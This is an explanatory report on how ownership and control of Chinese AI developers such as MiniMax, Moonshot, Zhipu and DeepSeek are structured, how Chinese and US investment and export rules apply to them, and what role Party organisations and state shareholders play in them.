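Yan Junjie, MiniMax's founder, and Pan Lin, an employee, were Shanghai MiniMax's registered shareholders. Their later stakes imply that Yan held about 99.5% and Pan about 0.5% before the group began to reorganise.

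MiniMax dismantled the structure in May and June 2025. An independent foreign investor first bought 1% of Shanghai MiniMax, making it a company with foreign investment. Lawyers often use this step to keep a later purchase outside the rules on foreign takeovers of purely domestic companies, and MiniMax's lawyers concluded that MiniMax did not need the Ministry of Commerce's approval. Shanghai Jizhi then bought the whole company for 9.9 million yuan, and the parties ended the contracts in June.

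That price, based on an independent valuation, was only about $1.4 million. In MiniMax's latest completed funding round, investors had valued the entire group at $3.1 billion. The company that dealt with Chinese customers was worth very little by itself, probably because the technology and most of the group's other assets were elsewhere in the group. This is normal for a VIE, whose contracts are designed to leave little value with its registered owners.

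MiniMax ended its VIE contracts about seven months before its shares began trading. An AI-generated summary of Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) wrongly gave the company as an example of a successful listing with a Cayman VIE.

### The licences are still in Yan's hands

MiniMax could own all of Shanghai MiniMax only because Shanghai MiniMax stopped holding the ICP licence. Two new companies, Shanghai Jizhi Wujie and Shanghai Jizhi Zongheng, now hold the licences that the group's apps and websites need. They also bought two web addresses, xingyeai.com and hailuoai.com, and rights in two pieces of software for 4.36 million yuan. Yan owns 99% of Wujie and Pan owns 1%, and Wujie owns all of Zongheng.

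The new companies help run MiniMax's apps and upload and promote content. MiniMax pays their costs plus a profit margin under a contract that runs until the end of 2028. With a VIE, the licensed company pays most of its profit to the group, but here the group pays the licensed companies. MiniMax presumably keeps the revenue from the apps.

The payments have been small. MiniMax paid the two companies $27,225 in the first nine months of 2025, though the companies had existed only since April. The annual limits on these payments rise from $4 million in 2026 to $5.6 million in 2028. Even the full $4 million would be less than 4% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2026.

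MiniMax says it could easily buy similar services elsewhere and that the web addresses aren't essential. This is plausible for routine support, but any replacement would need its own licence, and moving an app to another operator takes time. A dispute with Yan's companies could therefore interrupt some of MiniMax's services in mainland China. It would threaten the models and the overseas apps less, because MiniMax's own companies in Shanghai, Beijing and Singapore develop and run them.

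### Did Moonshot have the same structure?

Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) reported in April that Moonshot and StepFun, a rival developer, also used VIEs. Moonshot's contracts aren't public, so it is uncertain how much of the business depended on them and what its registered owners had promised.

Moonshot planned to move early investors onshore by buying back their shares in the Cayman company and having them invest the money in its main mainland company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 钛媒体's *Kimi估值500亿美元，月之暗面为什么急着拆掉海外架构？* (2026). The Information, reporting Moonshot's confidential application to list, said the company had already gone through the overhaul. At least some investors may therefore have moved before the Cayman company closed, but no public document gives the date the contracts ended or will end.

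Careful investors would want to receive their mainland shares before the contracts ended, or at the same time. If the contracts ended first, the registered owners would hold the mainland company with no contractual obligation to the offshore group, while the investors would still have shares only in the Cayman company.

New shares for the incoming investors could explain some of the growth in Moonshot's registered capital in August and September, but the register won't reliably show who owns the company until the move is complete. In a VIE, the registered owners' percentages may be very different from their stakes in the group, so Yang Zhilin's share of the mainland company before the overhaul would not have shown how much of Moonshot he owned.

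### Zhipu and DeepSeek

The law firm Han Kun (2026) cites Zhipu as a company that avoids this problem. Zhipu raised money through its mainland company and set up overseas subsidiaries under it, so its shareholders own part of the company that runs the business. A court could not take away their shares by voiding VIE contracts.

DeepSeek is also a mainland company. Its commercial investors have no votes because they are limited partners, but their partnerships own registered capital in DeepSeek itself. An investor in a Cayman company with a VIE may have more votes, but only in the offshore company. The offshore board has to rely on the contracts to direct the licensed company.

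### What if a registered owner refuses?

Suppose Kite Cayman's shareholders vote to remove the founder, who refuses to give up Kite Online. The new board can replace Kite Research's managers fairly directly, since the offshore group owns that company. Even this could take some time, because the founder might still have Kite Research's official seal, which Chinese companies use to sign documents.

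Kite Online's board would probably start with the voting proxy, which Kite Research could use to vote the founder's shares and elect new directors. But under China's Civil Code, someone who authorises another person to act for them can generally withdraw that authority at any time, although they may have to pay damages. The founder could therefore try to cancel the proxy even if it is irrevocable under the contract. The local registration office may also be unwilling to record new directors if both sides claim to represent the shareholder.

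Kite Research could then use its option to transfer the shares to a Chinese employee it trusts. If the founder refused to sign the transfer, Kite Research would need an order from an arbitration tribunal and a mainland court to enforce it. This could take months or years, during which the founder would still be registered as Kite Online's majority owner.

Under the Civil Code, Kite Research can't keep the pledged shares just because the borrower agreed to that before defaulting. It has a claim on their value, so the usual remedy is to sell them and take the proceeds. Kite Research would therefore need to find a Chinese buyer, and a friendly one if it still wanted to control Kite Online.

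Its strongest leverage would be outside the courts, because Kite Research owns the models and could cut off Kite Online's access to them. The founder would still have the licence, the web address and perhaps the bank account that receives subscriptions, but no model to sell. Kite Research could not offer the model to Chinese consumers without a licence, so both sides would have strong reasons to settle. The founder would have much more bargaining power if Kite had put its models and staff in the licensed company.

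The founder's own shares in the offshore parent also discourage a fight. Jinxin Technology disclosed that its VIE's registered owners were also shareholders in its Cayman company. If Kite Cayman were worth $10 billion, its founder's shares would be worth $3 billion. This incentive weakens as new investors dilute the founder's stake, and it may not work if the founder expects to lose the company anyway.

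### How Alibaba lost Alipay

The best-known VIE dispute involved Alipay, Alibaba's payments business. Yahoo was then Alibaba's largest shareholder, with about 43%, and Japan's SoftBank also had a large stake. In 2009 and 2010 Alibaba transferred Alipay to a mainland company that Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, controlled. Alibaba kept control of Alipay through contracts, which it ended in early 2011.

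Ma argued that this was necessary to obtain a payments licence, because China's central bank was concerned about foreign control, including control by contract. Yahoo said it learned of the change only at the end of March 2011. Alibaba disputed this and said its board had discussed Alipay's ownership earlier. In July the companies agreed that Alibaba would receive between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay went public or was sold, and regular payments in the meantime.

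Yahoo and SoftBank recovered some of the value through negotiation, but not control of Alipay. Ma was the main owner of the company bound by the contracts, and he also led the group that was supposed to enforce them. Even a well-written contract gives investors little protection when the same person runs both sides, so they also need an offshore board that can act against the founder. The case didn't test whether a Chinese court would enforce VIE contracts, because Alibaba itself had ended them.

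### The law today

China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, neither approves nor bans VIEs. A 2015 draft would have classified companies by who actually controlled them, so some VIEs with Chinese founders could have counted as Chinese. The final law dropped this test, but it defines foreign investment to include other methods set out in laws or State Council rules. The government could therefore bring VIEs under the foreign-ownership limits later without amending the law.

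The Supreme People's Court also issued rules for foreign investment contracts that took effect in January 2020. Judges should treat a contract as void if a foreigner uses it to invest in a banned sector. A contract to invest in a restricted sector is also void if the investment breaks the conditions, unless the parties fix the problem before the final judgment. The rules don't mention VIEs, so it's unclear whether a judge would apply them to a services agreement or a voting proxy. If one did, a company whose app only had to meet the 50% limit would have a better chance of saving its contracts than an online news service, which can't have foreign investors at all.

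China's securities regulator still lets a few companies with VIEs list abroad. Han Kun (2026) counted seven among the 131 companies cleared to list in Hong Kong in 2025, and one among the 88 cleared in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence that the government does not consider every VIE illegal. But the regulator's clearance doesn't bind a court in a dispute between a founder and investors, so investors still can't be sure that a court would enforce their contracts.

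Pressure to move onshore now extends beyond VIEs. The securities regulator has also told some offshore companies to reorganise even though they own their Chinese businesses through shares, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

### Why the founder can gain

A founder who is also the licensed company's registered owner has a second defence against investors. Even if investors can vote the founder out of the Cayman company, they would still need the founder's cooperation or a successful legal case to take over the licensed company. If they expect a long dispute, they may offer the founder better terms or decide not to attempt a removal.

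Yan hardly needed this protection while he sat on MiniMax's board, because his ten-vote shares gave him a majority. Those votes lapse if he leaves the board, but he owns his Wujie shares personally, whatever his position at MiniMax. A new board could take charge of the listed group and still have to negotiate with him over its mainland licences, or move its apps to another licensed company.

A founder's bargaining power may be greatest while a company is dismantling its VIE. At Moonshot, investors needed the mainland company's registered owners to approve new shares for them or transfer existing ones to them. If Yang was the main registered owner, as founders usually are, he could have used this to ask for extra votes or a larger stake. The investors had bargaining power too, because Moonshot needed their consent to close the Cayman company and list in Hong Kong.

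## Can foreigners invest in these developers or buy them?

Foreigners can buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and in most cases even Americans can legally do so. Investing in DeepSeek or Moonshot before they list is much harder, particularly for Americans, because the Chinese and American governments both restrict it. A foreign takeover of any of the four is very unlikely. In April 2026 China ordered the American company Meta to give up Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it.

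So far, these rules have cost founders potential buyers more than they have cost them money.

### Permission to list abroad

In 2021, according to Fortune, Chinese officials announced a data privacy investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in New York, and Didi eventually had to delist. Since 31 March 2023, companies have had to file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission before they list abroad, including in Hong Kong, so officials can now object before any shares trade.

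The rules cover mainland companies such as Zhipu. They also cover many offshore companies such as MiniMax, including ones incorporated in the Cayman Islands. An offshore company has to file if its mainland businesses provide at least half of its revenue, profit or assets, and either it operates mainly in China or most of its senior managers are Chinese citizens or live there.

A company must file with the regulator within three working days of applying to list on a foreign stock exchange. The regulator has 20 working days to respond, but this excludes time spent asking questions or consulting other ministries, so the process often takes months. A company can't list until the regulator has finished, which makes the filing a form of approval in practice.

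The rules forbid a listing if the authorities consider it a threat to national security or if there is a serious dispute over who owns the controlling shareholder's shares. The second condition could matter to Moonshot if Yang Zhilin counts as its controlling shareholder and the arbitration against him is still unresolved.

Listed companies have much more freedom to sell new shares. If they sell in the market where they are already listed, they only have to file within three working days after the sale. Zhipu could therefore sell new shares in July 2026 without first completing another filing.

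### When does China review a foreign investor?

China can also review foreign investments on national security grounds, under measures that took effect in 2021. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains the process in *The Meta-Manus deal*. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, leads the system jointly with the commerce ministry and houses the office that runs the reviews. Outside defence, foreign investors must file before a deal if it would give them control of a company in an important sector. These sectors include internet services and "key technologies", so an AI developer could easily qualify.

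A foreign investor can have control without owning a majority of the shares. It has control if its votes can materially influence the board or the shareholders' meeting, or if it can materially influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology in some other way. A foreign fund that bought 5% of DeepSeek through one of Liang Wenfeng's partnerships probably wouldn't have to file, because it would have no votes, but a foreign company with the same stake and a veto over DeepSeek's research budget probably would.

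A full review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, about five months in total, and officials can extend the last one. They can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. The measures also cover shares bought on a stock exchange, so a foreign company couldn't avoid them by buying up Zhipu's H shares.

Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a takeover of a developer by either company's offshore parent could technically need a review too. Officials would presumably treat it very differently from a purchase by Meta.

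### How Meta bought Manus and lost it

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as web research without step-by-step instructions. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company launched Manus in March 2025. Two months later, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round in the company.

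The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) described the move as a way round US limits on investing in Chinese AI companies. By the end of 2025, Manus had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*.

Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, at least four times its earlier valuation of $500 million. On 8 January the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it was assessing the deal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. The NDRC opened a security review the same month.

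On 27 April the NDRC's review office prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and required everyone involved to withdraw. Its one-line statement didn't name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Zhou believes the decision was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI acquisition under the 2021 measures.

The statement gave no detailed reasons. According to Zhou, Manus had developed its technology in China, with Chinese engineers and data linked to China, so officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid regulation. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) quotes a harsher phrase from a research institute at Fudan University, roughly translated as "going abroad by taking a bath".

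This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the measures cover Manus. They apply to direct and indirect foreign investment in China, and Manus had closed its Chinese offices. If officials can still treat a company as Chinese because its technology and staff came from China, founders have no clear way of knowing when it stops counting as Chinese.

The deal was hard to reverse because Meta had already paid for Manus and taken on its staff (Quartz, 2026). *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing links with Manus by June. In August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase. Meta had a strong reason to comply because Chinese advertisers brought it more than $18 billion in revenue in 2024,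 even though China blocks its social networks.

Manus's founders are running the company again, but its ownership is less clear. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had backed Manus before the sale to Meta, so China's decision to block the deal may leave Tencent with a larger stake than it had before.

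DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax still have their main operations in China. Manus couldn't be sold to Meta after it left China, so a foreign buyer has even less chance of acquiring any of these four.

### Selling a company as a technology export

China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

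The proposed bans are fairly narrow. They include models trained on the country's most sensitive data and agents built for defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The restrictions reach further. 荣 reported that the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

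- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

According to 荣, the export restrictions cover a change in corporate control involving a foreign party, as well as selling or licensing the technology abroad. A foreign company that bought Moonshot could therefore need an export licence even if every engineer and computer stayed in Beijing.

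Ordinary foreign customers would notice little change. The controls do not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Anyone can already download Moonshot's K3, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion and meets the ranking test, is also public.

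That exemption wouldn't help a buyer much. Someone paying billions for a developer would also want its unreleased models, training methods and internal code, none of which become public when the company releases a model.

荣 links the draft to the Manus case and to State Council rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. In his view, those rules govern how AI companies move their people and shares abroad, while the catalogue defines which technologies need protection. The commerce ministry, however, called changes to the catalogue routine and said they weren't aimed at any country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). Both accounts could be true. The ministry has revised the catalogue many times, but a clause on foreign control would close the route that Manus took.

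The public consultation ended on 15 November. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out, even though the final rules may differ.

### Did officials tell Moonshot to refuse American money?

US investors can probably still fund these developers if the government approves, but the evidence comes from a single news report. On 24 April 2026, three days before the Manus decision, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies, including Moonshot and StepFun, to reject US money in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters, Fortune and Quartz repeated it.

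Reuters first reported that officials had "told" ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, about similar limits, then corrected this to say they had "decided on" them. Shopifreaks' *China is restricting top AI firms including Moonshot, StepFun, and ByteDance* (2026), a blog post from two days later, still described all three companies as having received the instruction.

Neither Moonshot nor StepFun appears to have said publicly whether it received one. Moonshot's later fundraising is consistent with the report, since two of the investors named in its recent rounds, Meituan and Alibaba, are Chinese. But the company hasn't published a full list of investors, so Americans may have invested with approval or through funds based outside the US.

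The pressure to move ownership onshore is easier to confirm because the companies acted on it. Moonshot dropped its request for an exemption, and both it and StepFun planned to dismantle their offshore structures. The securities regulator could apply this pressure without a new law by declining to complete a company's filing.

Moving onshore can also push American investors out. Moonshot's investors reportedly have to reinvest the proceeds from their Cayman shares in the mainland company. For an American, that would probably count as a new investment in a Chinese AI developer, which US rules may forbid. An American shareholder could therefore end up with cash while the other investors get shares in the mainland company.

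### What the United States forbids

In 2023, President Joe Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese technology. The resulting rule, 31 CFR Part 850, took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to US companies, to anyone in the United States, and to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* explains that the rule also stops Americans from knowingly directing certain foreign deals. An American partner at a Singapore fund, for example, may have to stay out of the fund's decision to invest in a Chinese developer.

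The rule bans some investments and requires investors to report others to the Treasury. For most AI developers, which of these applies depends on how much computing went into training their models. An investment is illegal if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Between 10²³ and 10²⁵, investors usually only have to report it, unless the model is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

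A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the limit. Judging by V3 alone, an American fund could have invested in DeepSeek in early 2025 and reported the deal afterwards. The same model would have exceeded the limit if trained on about 45 trillion tokens, so the limit rules out more investments as developers train larger models on more data.

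On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The rules would carry out the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, passed by Congress in December 2025, which wrote the outbound investment programme into law and expanded it. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) called the prohibitions uncharacteristically broad for an administration that had mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

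Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026. The law firm O'Melveny gives 13 March 2027 as the deadline for final rules. The current rule stays in force until then.

Both versions let Americans buy many listed shares. The current rule allows these purchases if the buyers get only the ordinary rights of a minority shareholder. Wiseman and Tang (2026) reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would also exclude many stock purchases, as well as investments of up to $50,000. The new law also exempts underwriting for initial public offerings, which the current rule covers, so American banks should find it easier to help Chinese developers go public.

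The United States can also punish Chinese investors directly. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that had given seed money to a company founded by a former Google engineer, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). A US jury had convicted the engineer of stealing AI trade secrets.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

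In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, alleging that their AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Suppliers need a US licence to sell American chips, software and other controlled technology to a listed company, and the government normally refuses to grant one.

The list itself doesn't stop anyone from owning Zhipu's shares, but Part 850 bans any covered investment in an AI developer on the list, even if its models are well below the 10²⁵ limit. American venture funds therefore could not have joined Zhipu's last private funding rounds in 2025.

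Americans can still buy Zhipu's H shares on the exchange. The exemption for traded shares applies less clearly to an initial offering, because investors commit their money before trading starts. A company on the Entity List therefore has good reason to exclude US persons from the offering and leave them to buy from other shareholders later.

The US government may add other Chinese developers to the Entity List, as it did Zhipu. American companies have accused Chinese rivals of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. By mid-October 2026 the government had not listed any Chinese developer of downloadable models for distillation, according to Zhou Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

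The next table shows how the two sets of rules combine.

| Deal | Chinese rules | US rules for an American buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu or MiniMax shares, bought on the exchange | Generally allowed, unless the buyer gains control | Allowed with ordinary minority rights |
| A small stake in DeepSeek or Moonshot | Moonshot reportedly needs approval to take US money | Banned or reportable now; banned under the proposal |
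| Control of any of the four | Security review, and perhaps an export licence | Banned or reportable now; banned under the proposal |

A Saudi or Japanese investor faces only the Chinese rules, unless Americans help direct the deal. A Saudi Aramco fund already owns shares in Zhipu.

### Do the rules push developers towards state money?

Even for Zhipu, apparently the clearest case, the timing only partly supports a link between American restrictions and state investment. State-linked investors supplied most of its last private round just as the restrictions arrived, but they completed about half of their investment in December 2024, before the Entity List decision and before Part 850 took effect. The Entity List therefore can't explain the December money. Part 850 may have kept some American funds away, because investors already knew it was coming. The Chinese cities also had their own reasons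 to compete for Zhipu.

DeepSeek also took more state money as it grew. The state's share of its outside funding rose from about 3% in the first round to about 27% in the second, but private Chinese investors provided most of the money in both rounds, and DeepSeek had no foreign investors to replace.

Officials had reportedly given their instruction by late April, and Moonshot still raised $5.5 billion in its May and July rounds, with the July round exceeding its original target. This is the best evidence on whether refusing American money hurts a developer, though a less successful company might have found that money much harder to replace.

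The Hong Kong listings are the strongest evidence that these developers don't depend on the state. Zhipu's share sale in July raised far more than its state-linked investors had put in before the listing, and MiniMax sold shares and bonds the same month. Foreigners can invest through this market, though some of Zhipu's unnamed buyers may have been Chinese state funds.

Foreigners also own small parts of some developers indirectly, through shares in Chinese investors. Prosus, a Dutch company, owned about 23% of Tencent in 2025. If it still does, Tencent's 4.0% stake in DeepSeek gives Prosus an indirect interest of about 0.9%, more than twice the national AI fund's stake. Neither Tencent nor Prosus gets any votes in DeepSeek from these holdings.

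Founders have far fewer options if they want to sell the whole company. Meta paid Manus's owners several times its earlier valuation, and China has shown it will reverse such a sale. The remaining buyers are mostly Chinese internet companies, several of which develop competing models. A founder who doesn't want to sell to a rival will usually need to list the company on a stock market so that investors can sell their shares. If the listing is in Hong Kong, the securities regulator can delay it until the company changes its ownership structure, as Moonshot found.

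## What do Party committees and small state shareholdings do inside the companies?

The Communist Party has a legal right to organise inside private Chinese companies, but this gives it no vote on business decisions. All four developers probably employ enough Party members to need a Party organisation, although what any such organisation does there is unknown. The state sometimes gets a more direct role through a golden share, which is a small stake, often about 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat. In 2021 state bodies bought one in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. No similar deal is publicly known at the four developers. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is even smaller than the one in ByteDance's subsidiary, but the fund paid full price and reportedly got only ordinary votes.

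### What the law requires

Article 18 of the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* requires all companies, including private ones, to let the Party set up an organisation and to provide the conditions it needs to operate, such as time and space for meetings. The law, whose current version took effect in July 2024, covers companies incorporated on the mainland, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot's mainland company and MiniMax's subsidiaries in Shanghai and Beijing. It does not cover MiniMax's Cayman parent.

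Under the *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (China Daily, 2010), a workplace with at least three full Party members forms a Party organisation, and later versions have kept that number. A small group of members forms a branch, while a larger one may have a committee elected by the members or their delegates. The Party organisation one level up, often that of a city district or business park, must approve the arrangement. A company's Party secretary therefore answers to Party officials outside the company as well as to its managers.

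The Party constitution describes what Party organisations do in private companies, and the description has changed little since China Daily's *Key Reform Theories* included it in 2007. They carry out Party policy, oversee the company's compliance with the law, and lead its trade union and Communist Youth League. They are also supposed to unite the staff, protect everyone's legitimate interests and help the business grow. These duties do not let a Party branch approve a budget or replace a chief executive. However, overseeing legal compliance could matter more at an AI developer than at a furniture maker, because China regulates chatbots' output.

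Companies that list on the mainland must also follow the securities regulator's governance code. According to the shareholder advisory firm Glass Lewis, the 2018 version requires listed companies to establish Party organisations and state-controlled ones to write the Party's work into their articles of association. If these rules still apply when Zhipu and DeepSeek list in Shanghai, both will need a Party organisation, but neither will have to mention the Party's work in its articles.

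### The Party's role in state-owned companies

The Party has much more formal power in state-controlled companies. Under Mao Zedong, Party organisations ran state-owned businesses. Deng Xiaoping ended that role to make them more efficient, but in 2015 the leadership began a campaign to write a role for the Party into their charters.

The current Company Law also gives the Party a leading role in these companies. The lawyers Lewis and Wang note that this includes companies with foreign investors if the state holds a controlling share. Under Article 170, the Party organisation discusses major business matters and supports the board and other company bodies in their work.

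The board still makes the formal decision, but the Party committee can settle it beforehand if enough directors sit on both bodies. For example, a state-owned company might have nine directors and a seven-member Party committee, with five people on both. Suppose the committee supports a plan to build a data centre by four votes to three. Party rules require the minority to follow the majority, so all five directors on the committee should vote for the plan, giving it a majority on the board. Four committee members can therefore decide the matter, even if two of them are not directors.

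State-linked investors own about 17% of Zhipu and 5% of DeepSeek, far too little for Article 170 to apply to either company. But the article does apply to some of their investors. Yicai Global listed the state-controlled telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in DeepSeek's second funding round. Their Party committees may well have discussed the investment first, but this gives the Party no say in DeepSeek because neither operator has a vote.

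Governments control the managers of seven funds that together hold 10.4% of Zhipu's votes, and Party committees at those managers could discuss how to cast them. The Party's clearest formal way to influence a Zhipu shareholders' meeting is therefore through these investors, even if Zhipu has its own Party branch.

### Party clauses in company charters

In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) studied how companies responded to the 2015 campaign. They searched the filings of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen for Party clauses added to their articles of association between 2015 and 2018. The government had published ten model clauses for state-owned companies. Lin and Milhaupt found no public request for private companies to adopt these clauses during those years.

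About 90% of the state-owned companies added at least one clause, as did 143 of the 2,438 private companies, or just under 6%. The next table lists some of the main clauses and shows how many of the companies that added any chose each one.

| Clause | State-owned | Private |
|---|---:|---:|
| The company will have a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The company will fund Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
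| The board consults the Party committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Managers consult the Party committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The chairman is also the Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

Nearly all the private companies in this group promised to have a Party committee, but only about a third required the board to consult it. That third is about 50 companies, or 2% of all the private companies in the study.

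Shareholders could also block a clause, because changing a company's articles requires two-thirds of the votes. In January 2017 a proposal at Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to get two-thirds. Officials then temporarily suspended such amendments at companies where the state owned less than two-thirds of the shares. The company tried again in May, and the proposal passed almost unanimously.

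The same voting rule would let some founders block a Party clause. Liang Wenfeng could do so on his own at DeepSeek, and Zhipu's founders could do so at Zhipu unless turnout was unusually high. Officials could still press the founders to vote for the clause.

### Control or a show of loyalty?

Chen and Lin (2021), in *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies*, describe the campaign as the Party's attempt to strengthen its control of listed companies. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that most private companies used the clauses to signal loyalty without giving the Party a formal role in their decisions. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin co-wrote both papers, and their conclusions are compatible, since the Party may have wanted more control than private companies were willing to give.

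Data on political connections supports the signalling explanation. About 64% of the private companies with Party clauses had a director or chief executive who had held a fairly senior government or Party post, compared with 47% of the companies without clauses. In Lin and Milhaupt's statistical model, having such a person raised the chance of adopting a clause by nearly three percentage points, a large increase given an average of under 6%. But these connections had only a weak effect on which clauses a company chose. If the Party had been using these people to take over decisions, their companies should have adopted clearly stronger clauses.

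Other evidence supports the control explanation. Large private companies tended to choose the same kinds of clauses as state-owned ones, while small private companies mostly kept to symbolic promises. All four developers are now worth more than $10 billion based on their latest completed share sales, so they may face more pressure than the average private company in the study. Some state-owned companies also rewrote their clauses several times after negotiating with officials, which suggests both sides expected the wording to matter.

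A Hong Kong listing may weaken the Party's formal role. Among the state-owned companies with Party clauses, those that also traded in Hong Kong or abroad adopted about 1.2 fewer of the ten clauses, mostly because they left out those about personnel. Investors there may have been less willing to accept the Party's influence over appointments. Very few private companies in the study had a second listing, so it's uncertain whether the same applies to Zhipu and MiniMax.

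The 6% figure probably understates the Party's presence in private companies today. In December 2019, a year after the study's data ends, the Party's Central Committee and the State Council for the first time called on private companies to set up Party committees. A law on the private economy that took effect in May 2025 gives Party organisations in these companies a role in political guidance.

A Party organisation can operate in a company whose charter never mentions it. Lin and Milhaupt looked for evidence of this in public information on 113 state-owned companies without Party clauses in their charters. They found only three where the board or managers consulted the Party committee before deciding, and 14 where the chairman was also Party secretary. This suggests that the Party usually had a smaller role where the clauses were missing, at least at state-owned companies, though informal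 conversations between a chairman and a Party official would leave no public record.

A Party secretary's other job at the company may matter more than the company's charter. Zhang Fuping was both ByteDance's Party committee secretary and its editor-in-chief, according to Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate data. An editor-in-chief can influence what millions of people see, so a Party secretary in that job has much more power over the company's products than one who works in human resources.

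### Do the four developers have Party organisations?

A brief web search for each developer found no named Party branch, secretary or activity at DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax. This is weak evidence that they have none, because companies often tell outsiders little about these bodies. In a 2018 survey that Lin and Milhaupt cite, a fifth of foreign institutional investors didn't know that Chinese companies had Party committees.

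Most or all of the four probably have enough Party members to form a branch, which requires at least three. The Party has about 100 million members, or roughly one in eleven Chinese adults. At that rate, the 426 current and former employees in Zhipu's largest staff partnership would include nearly 40 members. The rate among AI engineers could be very different, but it would have to be extremely low for a company with hundreds of staff to have fewer than three. Members at a smaller company can share a branch with neighbouring businesses.

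Claims about DeepSeek's Party links tend to rely on other evidence. The US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia (RFA, 2025) reported that DeepSeek had strong connections with the Party, and pointed to a national designation for one of the hedge fund High-Flyer's companies. Jamestown's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* similarly reports that the science ministry named another of the fund's companies, Hangzhou High-Flyer Technology, a national high-tech enterprise in 2020 and again in 2023.

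Hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies have this status, which lasts for three years and mainly brings a lower tax rate. It is good evidence that High-Flyer met the ministry's criteria, but not that the Party directs DeepSeek. Jamestown also found that DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of 30 main drafters of a planned national standard on automated decision-making. Drafting a standard brings a company into regular contact with officials, but also gives it a chance to influence the rules.

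China's leaders can also tell founders their priorities directly at meetings, without going through a Party branch, though attending one doesn't mean a founder takes orders. Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier* reports that Yan Junjie spoke at a symposium chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 19 January 2026, ten days after MiniMax's shares began trading. The symposium gathered opinions on the government's annual work report and its next five-year plan. Liang had attended an earlier one.

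### ByteDance's golden share

Sayari's *Investigation Brief* says a golden share can carry vetoes over strategic decisions, a board seat and authority over content. It describes Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as state-controlled through such shares, but the evidence from the ByteDance deal supports a narrower conclusion.

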